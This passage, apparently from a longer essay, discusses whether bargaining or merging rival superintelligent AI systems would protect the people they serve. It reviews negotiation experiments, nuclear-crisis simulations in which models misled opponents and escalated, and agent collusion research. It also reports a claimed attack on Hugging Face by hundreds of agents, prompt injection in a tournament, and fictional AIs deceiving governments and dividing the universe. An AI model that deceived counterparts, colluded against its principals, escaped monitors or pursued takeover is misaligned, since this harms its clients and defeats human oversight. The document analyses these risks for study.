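The successor could have an off switch that works only if both governments turn a key. Both original systems would then be corrigible in the same way, which Dai's objection allows, and neither government could shut down the successor to extort the other. The governments could still stop the successor together if it harmed both countries. But if it mistakenly sent almost all the water to A's country during a drought, B's government couldn't stop it without A's key, and A's government might not want to turn it.

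## How do today's AI systems behave when they bargain or compete for others?

No superintelligent systems exist, so nobody can observe how they bargain. But researchers have had today's language models haggle over household goods for real people and lead fictional countries through nuclear crises.

### Bargaining over chips and prices

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and a purpose-built program in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for each of the other colours, from 10 cents to a dollar. The players take turns proposing swaps, and the other two accept or refuse. The people could keep their winnings.

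The purpose-built program, a Bayesian agent, starts with the correct odds for the other players' values and updates them whenever a player accepts or refuses an offer. It then makes the offer with the highest expected gain. Suppose blue chips are worth 90 cents each to it. If it offers 10 green chips for 8 blue ones, it stands to gain \$2.20, and there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of the other two players would profit by accepting. If it offers 9 green chips for 10 blue ones, it stands to gain \$4.50, but the chance falls to 63 per cent. The second offer is worth more on average, \$2.82 against \$1.82.

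Groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the largest possible total gain, even though they often refused each other's offers. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 per cent and language models up to 62 per cent. Although these scores were similar, people tended to propose swaps that looked fair, while GPT-4o proposed swaps that gave a lot to the other side, which other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted.

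The study's main weakness is that every group contained only one kind of player. A model that concedes a lot may do well among others like it but badly against a Bayesian agent, and rival systems from different developers could easily be mismatched in this way. The two models also date from 2024, and the two newer ones that Qian and colleagues tried could not reliably propose valid trades.

When two language models negotiate, it's hard to tell whether one did well or the other did badly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this problem by using an opponent whose rules they had written. Their test, TERMS-Bench, gave 13 language models the same 1,800 price negotiations. The opponent had a secret price limit and degree of urgency, and its manner ranged from conciliatory to aggressive. In some negotiations no price could satisfy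 both sides, so the right result was no deal.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 and a seller would accept 60, leaving 40 to share. A buyer's agent that always agrees on 90 gets a quarter of that. An agent that agrees on 70, but reaches a deal only 80 per cent of the time, gets $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$ of it on average. The leading models almost always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much they gained, how well they judged the opponent and how reliably they kept to the rules. Counting deals would have missed these differences, and it would also give a perfect score to a system A that accepted 40 units of water when it could expect 48 from a war.

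TERMS-Bench can also show why an agent falls short. The researchers gave agents the best possible estimate of the opponent's secrets, and in another version told them the secrets outright. An agent that still bargains badly when it knows the secrets has trouble using information, not just finding it. However, the opponent follows fixed rules, so it can't look for an agent's weaknesses and exploit them, as a real rival would.

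### Clients with stronger and weaker agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bought and sold cars, electronics and homes on behalf of simulated users. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its user's budget. OpenAI's o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller, while the much older GPT-3.5 was weakest overall. Most of the other models made about 9.6 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

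A good agent mattered more to sellers than to buyers. Changing the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. In a separate test of six sizes of the Qwen model, larger versions got better terms as both buyers and sellers.

Some agents made mistakes that would have cost real users money. Buyers went over budget or paid more than the retail price, and sellers accepted less than the wholesale cost. Buyers with large budgets also settled too easily, although their instructions were to get the lowest price they could. A government might have the same problem if it told its AI system the worst deal it would accept. No real users gained or lost anything in this experiment, and GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs.

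In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had AI agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees, each of whom it gave \$100 to spend. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then traded without asking them for approval. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000 in total. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had.

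The company also ran three other markets with the same people and goods, but carried out none of the trades. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got \$2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid \$2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large, since half of all items sold for \$12 or less. Opus sold a broken bicycle for \$65 in one market, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for \$38 in another.

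People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Haiku's deals an average of 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

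This was a small trial in which volunteers who work for the developer traded with colleagues. The market with real deals used only Opus, so nobody lost money to a stronger agent. People might look more carefully at a bad deal if it were binding. But the volunteers could compare all four sets of results, which most clients could never do.

Better instructions might help a client with a weak agent, but the evidence is mixed. In the employees' market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference after allowing for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which instructions mattered more. In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents that all used GPT-4o-mini, and the agents then held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy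 and a job.

Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals, and they gained more overall in negotiations over several issues. But they got less from the deals they reached than colder agents did, while dominant agents got more. Some entrants also used prompt injection, writing messages that the other agent mistakes for instructions. The tournament tested only one small model and did not assign warmth at random, so the people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

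### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) looked at how models behave in a crisis that could end in nuclear war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose from 30 actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

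In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a full-scale nuclear attack. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent became less aggressive only 25 per cent of the time.

The models also misled each other. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. Once the conflict reached nuclear levels, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its moves, and its opponents failed to adapt. This is a problem for any system that judges a rival by its record, because a rival can easily keep small promises and then break a large one.

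GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from 0 to 75 per cent with a deadline. Its opponents had often learned to expect restraint and were surprised when it escalated. A losing side has a reason to fight before a deadline, just as it does before a rival finishes a weapon, because waiting makes its position worse. Payne couldn't completely separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that accompanied them.

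Three of Payne's games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model chose it in only one, and that model was Gemini. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the simulation escalated it to represent an accident. Such accidents happened 46 times in 21 games. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that they could only make an action more aggressive and that Payne included them in the models' totals.

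Counting the games that included nuclear use also makes that use look more constant than it was. An average game had about 31 actions. If a random one in ten actions used nuclear weapons, 96 per cent of games would include at least one. Neither point explains the lack of concessions, because the accidents affected only nuclear-level actions.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that simulations like this provide data about language models, not about how people would behave in a war. It also suggests that the models are aggressive because of the text they learn from. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons and tend to keep their doubts private, so models rarely learn from those doubts. If this is right, the models may be imitating how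 people write about crises instead of working out what would be best for the country they represent.

Others see more value in these simulations. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from, and that simulations let strategists test their theories on many more. Researchers can also check the models against history. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, compares the models' actions with those of governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015.

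There is direct evidence that role-play changes what models are willing to do. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models in the study answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. In the scenario, the models advised a country that could destroy its rival without risk of retaliation. They were told that the country's leaders expected to win, and the prompt did not mention civilians or morality.

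Touchent asked in four languages, 30 times for each situation. The table shows how often four of the models launched when asked in English and in Japanese.

| Model | Losing without a strike | Evenly matched | Winning anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
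| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

The language in which a model reasoned seemed to matter more than the language of the question. When Claude Sonnet was already winning and the prompt was in English, it launched 93 per cent of the time if told to reason in English and 37 per cent of the time if told to reason in Japanese. The scenario is extremely artificial, so these percentages don't predict what a model would advise in a real crisis. But they show that a government could test its system thoroughly in one language and still be wrong about how it would behave in another.

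### Agents that side with each other

If A and B rewrote themselves to pursue a common utility function, they would become two agents with one goal. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, studied agents in roughly this position. They gave groups of language models a shared task, such as dividing up software work or transferring patients between hospitals, and looked for agents that formed a smaller group with a goal of its own. They describe such an agent as if it were maximising

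$$(1-\lambda)\,F_{\text{shared}} + \lambda\,F_{\text{private}},$$

where $F_{\text{shared}}$ is the score for the shared task and $F_{\text{private}}$ is the score for the smaller group's goal. A fully cooperative agent has $\lambda = 0$, and an agent that ignores the shared task has $\lambda = 1$.

The researchers measured collusion by comparing the agents' actions with what would have been best for the whole group and, separately, by having a language model judge the agents' messages. They tested 19 models by giving two agents a secret channel but no private goal. Most of the models still showed some tendency to collude.

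The two measures often gave different results. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then did not, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Anyone who read only the messages would have overestimated the harm, but without them the attempt would have gone unnoticed.

The word "collusion" may also make some of this behaviour sound worse than it was. One of Nakamura and colleagues' examples of unprompted collusion is a message in which an agent tells its partner which job it is taking and suggests they avoid doing the same work. Two agents with a private channel might favour each other simply because they find it easier to coordinate.

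Agents have also cooperated on a much larger scale. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unsanctioned attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Because all of them came from one developer and none served a rival client, the incident provides little evidence about whether A and B would cooperate against their own countries.

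### Would superintelligent systems behave the same way?

Some of these results come from a lack of ability. A superintelligent system should not go over budget by accident or propose an invalid trade. Warmth may also become less of an advantage, because it helped by producing more deals, and the leading models on TERMS-Bench already reach nearly all the deals they can.

The advantage of having a stronger agent seems more likely to last, because it depends on the gap between the two agents and not on how capable they are overall. If Hibbard was right that a few minds will be far more capable than the rest, that gap could be much larger than the one between Opus and Haiku. However skilled A was, B could still refuse any deal that seemed worse than war, although A might mislead it about B's chances of winning.

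The rates of escalation are the finding least likely to carry over to superintelligent systems. If they come from the books and articles that models learn from, a system with different training could behave very differently. But since deadlines and language affected the models' behavior, tests may miss how a system acts under other conditions. System A might show restraint through years of trials and then attack when it expects to lose its advantage, a situation in which its clients had never seen it tested.

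The experiments also left out most of what Hibbard's proposal depends on. The leaders in Payne's games could send each other signals, but they could not make a binding agreement, inspect each other's goals or build a joint successor. Their failure to make peace is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done with those options. The agents in the Colosseum study already had a common goal, so they never had to negotiate one. A closer test would give agents different clients and let them choose between competing and adopting a common utility function that they could not later abandon.

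## Would a bargain between the systems protect the people they serve?

Hibbard's systems cooperate to protect their own clients. For their bargain to protect people in general, four things have to be true:

1. Every system pursues its clients' interests.
2. Every group of people has a system.
3. Each system is powerful enough to win acceptable terms.
4. The terms last when the balance of power changes.

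If any of these is false, the systems can still reach a deal that is Pareto optimal for them and terrible for somebody else.

### Systems that bargain for themselves

Suppose B is misaligned and wants water to cool its own computers rather than to irrigate its country's farms. Nash's rule still gives it 42 units, but the farmers get none of them. If A is misaligned too, the systems can avoid a war by dividing the whole river between themselves, leaving neither country any water.

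A participant in the discussion of Dai's 2019 post compared this to colonial history. The European powers constantly fought each other while dividing up much of Africa, Asia and South America, and they often cut their local allies out of the final settlement. Rival AIs might likewise make a deal at people's expense, even if people expect the AIs' different designs, goals and owners to make them keep each other in check. The comparison is weak for systems that faithfully serve their clients, because the European governments never represented the people they colonised. But it shows that rivals can exploit a third party without trusting each other or even making peace.

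Another comparison is with orangutans, which have gained nothing from voluntary exchange, although it has been very good for humans. Orangutans can do things that humans can't, but they have nothing to offer that humans want to trade for. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that humans are causing a mass extinction of other species without intending to. Even if a superintelligent system did trade with people, the trades could hurt them, because people make systematic mistakes about what is good for them. To rule out harmful trades, somebody would have to work out what is good for people, which is a large part of the alignment problem that trade was supposed to avoid.

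*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) finds that very unequal partnerships in biology last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. When the need ends, the weaker partner may disappear. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, which help most complex cells produce energy, after it acquired a substitute for one of their functions. Most horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

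However, people can at least try to choose the goals of the systems they build, whereas orangutans had no say in what humans would want. People might not have to succeed every time, because if just one of the merging systems is aligned with its clients, the common utility function will give some weight to human interests.

### When a small weight is enough

A small weight could go a long way if human needs are cheap to meet. Suppose A serves its country faithfully, B wants water for its computers, and their merged system gives A's people a weight of $w$ and B's goal a weight of $1-w$. Each unit of water adds 0.01 to B's utility. A's people need ten units to live well and have no use for more, so each of the first ten units adds 0.1 to their utility. The merged system will give them those ten units if

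$$0.1\,w > 0.01\,(1-w),$$

which means that $w$ must be more than about 9 per cent. If better farming reduced their needs to a single unit, a weight of 1 per cent would be enough.

This stops working if people can always use more. If A's people value every unit of the river equally, this is the linear case again, and the merged system gives them nothing unless their weight is at least one half. People's desire for food and shelter is not linear, but some of their other goals may be. For example, someone who wants as many happy people as possible to exist could use every planet.

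A small weight can also become too small to protect the people as B's technology improves. If B learns to do ten times as much with each unit of water, and the merged system keeps the original scales, each unit adds 0.1 to B's side. The people then need a weight above one half to be sure of their ten units.

Mohseni proved a more general version of this for an AI that no longer needs people. The AI gives human welfare a weight of $\alpha$ and its own goal a weight of $1-\alpha$. Its capability $\kappa$ is how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources. People need a share $x_h$ of the resources to live as well as they did before AI, and $u_H'(x_h)$ is how much they would gain from each extra unit at that point. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the weight it must give to human welfare is

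$$\alpha^* = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + u_H'(x_h)}.$$

If an extra unit of resources is worth the same to both sides, $\alpha^*$ is one half. If it is worth 99 times as much to the AI, $\alpha^*$ is 0.99. An AI that became ever more capable and could always use more resources would therefore have to care almost only about people. The exact numbers depend on the units used to measure each side's utility.

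The requirement stays lower if the AI's goal can be satisfied, or if technology makes resources more productive for people as fast as it does for the AI. Mohseni doubts this could continue forever, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

An aligned system may also have trouble surviving if the systems don't merge. Suppose aligned systems leave 10 per cent of their resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything and use it to grow. Monitors catch 30 per cent of the misaligned systems and confiscate 40 per cent of their resources. A misaligned system then loses 12 per cent on average, which is more than the 10 per cent it keeps from people, so misaligned systems die out. If the monitors caught only 20 per cent, the average loss would be 8 per cent and misaligned systems would spread.

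If the monitors are AIs from the same population, they become less reliable as misaligned systems spread. In the example with a 30 per cent detection rate, misaligned systems take over once they make up more than one sixth of the population. A merger could prevent this by ending the competition, but only if it included every powerful system and stopped anyone from building new ones.

### People without a system

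*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that states seeking more international influence will commission the most powerful AIs and will want them to serve national interests rather than humanity's. Most countries, and people whose own governments ignore them, would probably not have such a system.

The interests of people without a system might still count because others care about them. Hibbard considered letting people opt out of his design completely, so that the system would not observe them closely or model their values. He wrote that only other people's compassion would then protect them.

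The third country on the river would be in the same position. Suppose the clients of A and B each value a unit of benefit to the third country one tenth as much as a unit for themselves, and care nothing about each other. A merged system that weights A and B equally scores a unit of benefit to A's country at 0.5, and one to the third country at

$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.1.$$

The third country therefore gets water only if it would benefit more than five times as much from it. Drinking water might meet this standard, but irrigation probably would not. The people there would survive but lose their farms. How much water they got would depend on what A's and B's clients cared about, not on what the people there wanted.

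Hibbard thought something like this was the most likely future for most of humanity. He expected that people of average intelligence would be unable to compete, and that the most intelligent minds would meet their physical needs out of compassion. But he accepted that those minds might let them die instead. He considered a safeguard that would calculate how each person would rate the future and forbid any action that lowered anyone's rating too far. This could protect people who had no system, but he expected it would be hard to enforce on several systems with conflicting goals. It would be easier to build into a single merged system, although A and B would have to give up water for people who took no part in the negotiations.

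A system might also take people's interests into account because it needs something from them. Mohseni showed that this helps only those who can't be undercut. Suppose the merged system needs people to maintain its sensors in the mountains. If only one village can do the work, it can demand good terms. If two villages can do it equally well, each will undercut the other until neither gets more than it would have had without a deal. The villages could avoid this by negotiating together. Mohseni applies the same reasoning to proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. Whoever controls the hardware has leverage over the AI, but everyone else depends on how that group treats them.

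### Would shared law protect the weak?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that a law everyone accepts matters more than whether AIs share human values. In Mohseni's summary, people could then live on retirement income from their property. The hope is that AIs would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same laws would protect people too weak to enforce them. For example, System A might leave a farmer's land alone because seizing it would weaken the rule that stops System B from seizing A's dams.

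Dai replied that this would not work if AIs could merge. Merged AIs would have no large conflicts with each other, so they would not need laws to keep the peace, let alone the same laws people use. He also thought that even if many people survived in retirement, humanity would probably lose an enormous part of what it could have achieved.

One reader doubted that AI would change so much, because most technologies have not disrupted long-term trends in how societies resolve conflicts. If mergers are too hard to verify, the systems may still need laws, which would strengthen Hanson's argument. But those laws might cover only the systems. The participant who compared AIs to the colonial powers said that a Native American who expected to benefit from the laws that kept peace between European nations would have been disastrously wrong.

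The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that they gain more from trading with people than from robbing them. Their proposal does not cover the most capable AIs, which may not need anything from people. Mohseni argues that such laws would protect people only while they had something to trade or could still make conflict harmful to the AIs. After that, something else would have to enforce the laws for them, either another AI, whose goals people would then depend on, or a rule built into the AI itself, which would be a form of alignment.

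### Deals that are better than war but worse than before

Even a perfectly loyal system can win only what its bargaining position allows. Suppose a treaty gave each country 50 units of water before anyone built A and B. Now that the systems exist, a war would leave B with an average of 32 units, so Nash's rule gives it 42. The deal avoids war and wastes nothing, and B was right to accept it, but its country has lost 8 units because the two systems exist. Mohseni points out more generally that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which may be less than it had before the sides met. The clients may not notice if their system could have done better. In Anthropic's trial, the people represented by the weaker agent did not notice.

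People are in a worse position if they have to bargain with an AI that doesn't care about them at all. In Mohseni's model, their leverage is that they may supply things the AI needs and may be able to damage it if the talks fail. Suppose the AI would lose 25 per cent of its output without human help, and people could destroy another 10 per cent. The AI would then give up at most 35 per cent of its resources to keep them cooperating. If people need 30 per cent to live as well as before, a deal that meets this need is possible, though the AI might bargain hard and offer less. Once robots have reduced the AI's dependence on people to 5 per cent, it will give up at most 15 per cent. As the AI becomes more capable, the damage people can threaten also shrinks relative to its output.

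*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a similar point about countries with nuclear weapons. Two countries that can destroy each other have a reason to negotiate, but that reason may disappear if one finds a reliable way to destroy the other first.

Thompson (2025) is more optimistic in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He asks what would stop an AI that wants resources and gives human welfare no weight from taking everything. He argues that if people can move to territory run by a rival AI, the first AI will take less so that it doesn't lose them and their future output.

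If people can't leave, a patient AI still has a reason to let them keep producing. Suppose they grow 100 units of food a year. If the AI takes half each year, by the third year it has more than the 100 units it would get by taking everything once and receiving nothing afterwards. If the AI has no long-term stake in people, they can refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless it pays in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires people who can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and an AI that cares only about the short term.

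A merger would take away one of these protections, because a farmer who fled from A's country to B's would still be under the merged system. The other protections depend on people producing something the AI can't get more cheaply elsewhere. In Cai and colleagues' model, the AIs never buy from people, so a threat to stop producing would be useless.

### Would the terms last?

If A and B merge, neither can break its promise to the other, but the people they serve may be unable to hold the merged system to its promises. Before the merger, A might have needed its country's help against B. Afterwards there is no B to fight, so the people have less to bargain with. Any protection they want needs to be in the merged system's utility function from the start.

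Mohseni examined a related problem in which people can still stop AI development. Suppose people currently get 40 units of value and the AI gets 60. A more capable AI would raise the total to 200, but it would be strong enough to leave people with only 30. People would therefore stop development, even though both sides would be better off if people got 60 and the AI got 140. The AI could persuade them to continue by binding itself to give them more than 40, but it might later be clever enough to get around whatever enforced the promise. Mohseni recommends making any such commitment while people can still halt development, because a later one would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

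The terms could also become outdated. Hibbard wanted a system to keep relearning people's values as humanity changed. But if A's side of the common utility function could change after the merger, B would be agreeing to demands it couldn't foresee. B might insist that A's side never change, and future generations would then live under the values people held when the deal was made.

### Two stories about Consensus-1

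In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story about the next few years of AI development, with two endings. (Scott Alexander also wrote the essay that introduced the paperclip and thumbtack AIs.) Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, then published another story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In both, rival AIs create a joint system called Consensus-1. Both are fiction, and much of the first is guesswork, according to its foreword. They can show which assumptions lead to which outcomes, but they are not evidence about what will happen.

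In the ending of *AI 2027* where the race continues, Consensus-1 is a compromise between an American system, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterparts. Agent-5's purpose is to make the world safe for an earlier system, Agent-4, whose goals are roughly to do impressive research and gain knowledge, resources and power. The deal works well for the AIs. By the end, laboratories and data centres cover the Earth, and the AIs have begun to spread into space. Humanity is gone, apart from genomes and some brain scans in a memory bank. The AIs have engineered human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

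In the 2026 story, three AI systems negotiate. Elara-3 is aligned with the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and the Chinese system Deep-2 are misaligned and have enough conventional and biological weapons to make a war catastrophic. They care little about the Earth, so they leave it to Elara-3 and negotiate over the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the other quarter for its clients. The three systems design Consensus-1 to enforce the deal, and it eventually runs on most of the world's AI chips.

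Humanity survives in this version, becomes rich and settles other galaxies, but permanently loses three quarters of space. Elara-3 tells the White House about the whole deal, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 mention only an arms control treaty to the governments they advise. The Chinese government and other authoritarian governments later fall, having learned too late that the AIs had betrayed them.

The most important difference between the two deals is that an aligned system took part in the second, but this did not guarantee good terms. Shortly before the talks, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. A split in proportion to each side's chance of winning would have given them about a tenth of space, but they got three quarters. In the story, this was because Elara-3 wanted to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represented, preferred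 a smaller share to the risk of losing everything. Its rivals were much more willing to gamble. So a system's concern for its clients can lead it to accept a worse deal, just as a country that dislikes gambling with its water gets less under Nash's rule.

The other ending of *AI 2027* assumes that a similar negotiation has a different result. An aligned American system gets most of space because its side is more powerful, and a misaligned Chinese system gets the rest. The Chinese system is willing to let the Americans overthrow China's government in return for a few per cent more of space.

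The 2026 story's author tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. He wasn't sure whether the problems reflected something about the world or only the limits of his imagination. He also found it hard to say whether the deal was more likely to hold or to collapse into a world war, and chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to model. Both stories assume that rival AIs could give a joint system goals they all trusted, which nobody yet knows how to do. Even the AIs in the AI Futures Project's story are not completely confident that they have succeeded.

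### Should people negotiate first?

Hibbard called the choice between one superintelligent system and several "a real dilemma". Interactions among several systems would be too hard to predict for anyone to be confident that they would help people. A single system would have absolute power over humanity, and whoever controlled it would be greatly tempted to abuse that power. His proposed bargain faces both problems because it begins with several systems in unpredictable competition and, if it succeeds, ends with one system or a group that acts as one.

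Choosing a single system from the start would also be difficult. Hibbard warned that if companies and nations couldn't agree on one, those barely able to build their own might cut corners on ethics. But if people did agree, they could decide what the shared system should value before anyone built it, rather than rely on their systems to settle the question later.

MIRI's *New paper*, a post about Critch's theorem, gives developers a reason to work together. It argues that superintelligent systems aligned with different groups differ little from each other compared with how much either differs from a misaligned system. Suppose a developer values a system aligned with its own group at 100, one aligned with its rival at 80, a shared one at 90 and a misaligned one at 0. The developer has an even chance of winning a race, so an aligned winner is worth 90 to it on average. If the winner's rushed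 system has a 40 per cent chance of being misaligned, the race is worth $0.6 \times 90 = 54$. If working together cuts that risk to 20 per cent, the shared system is worth $0.8 \times 90 = 72$.

A more confident developer would reach the opposite conclusion. If it thought there was no risk of misalignment and a 95 per cent chance of winning, it would value the race at 99. MIRI notes that developers disagree widely about how hard alignment is, so some may see little reason to cooperate even if the danger is real.

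Critch's theorem describes what kinds of deal the developers could make, but MIRI points out that it doesn't account for the parties having different prospects if the talks fail. The parties also need a reason to report their goals honestly, and the system would have to start work while it was still learning what those goals were. People would face these problems whether they negotiated themselves or left it to their systems. But human negotiators could consult the public, reconsider a bad draft or abandon the project. They could also invite the third country, which could send a delegate without having a superintelligent system.

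In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, American and Chinese diplomats discuss merging their research into one international project. Neither side wants to be seen to give in, and neither is convinced that technical checks could guarantee the other's honesty, so they end up doing nothing. Later, the committee in charge of the American system asks whether its rules should balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans. The committee mostly avoids these questions because it has more urgent business.

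Hibbard wanted the law to recognise the people who design and manage advanced AI as agents of all humanity. He also wanted them to work in public, so that others could check whether they were serving humanity or themselves. He thought societies could correct bad political decisions but probably not a bad decision about AI. If A's and B's governments published a draft of their shared system's utility function, the country downstream could see that the function gave its farms no weight in time to object.
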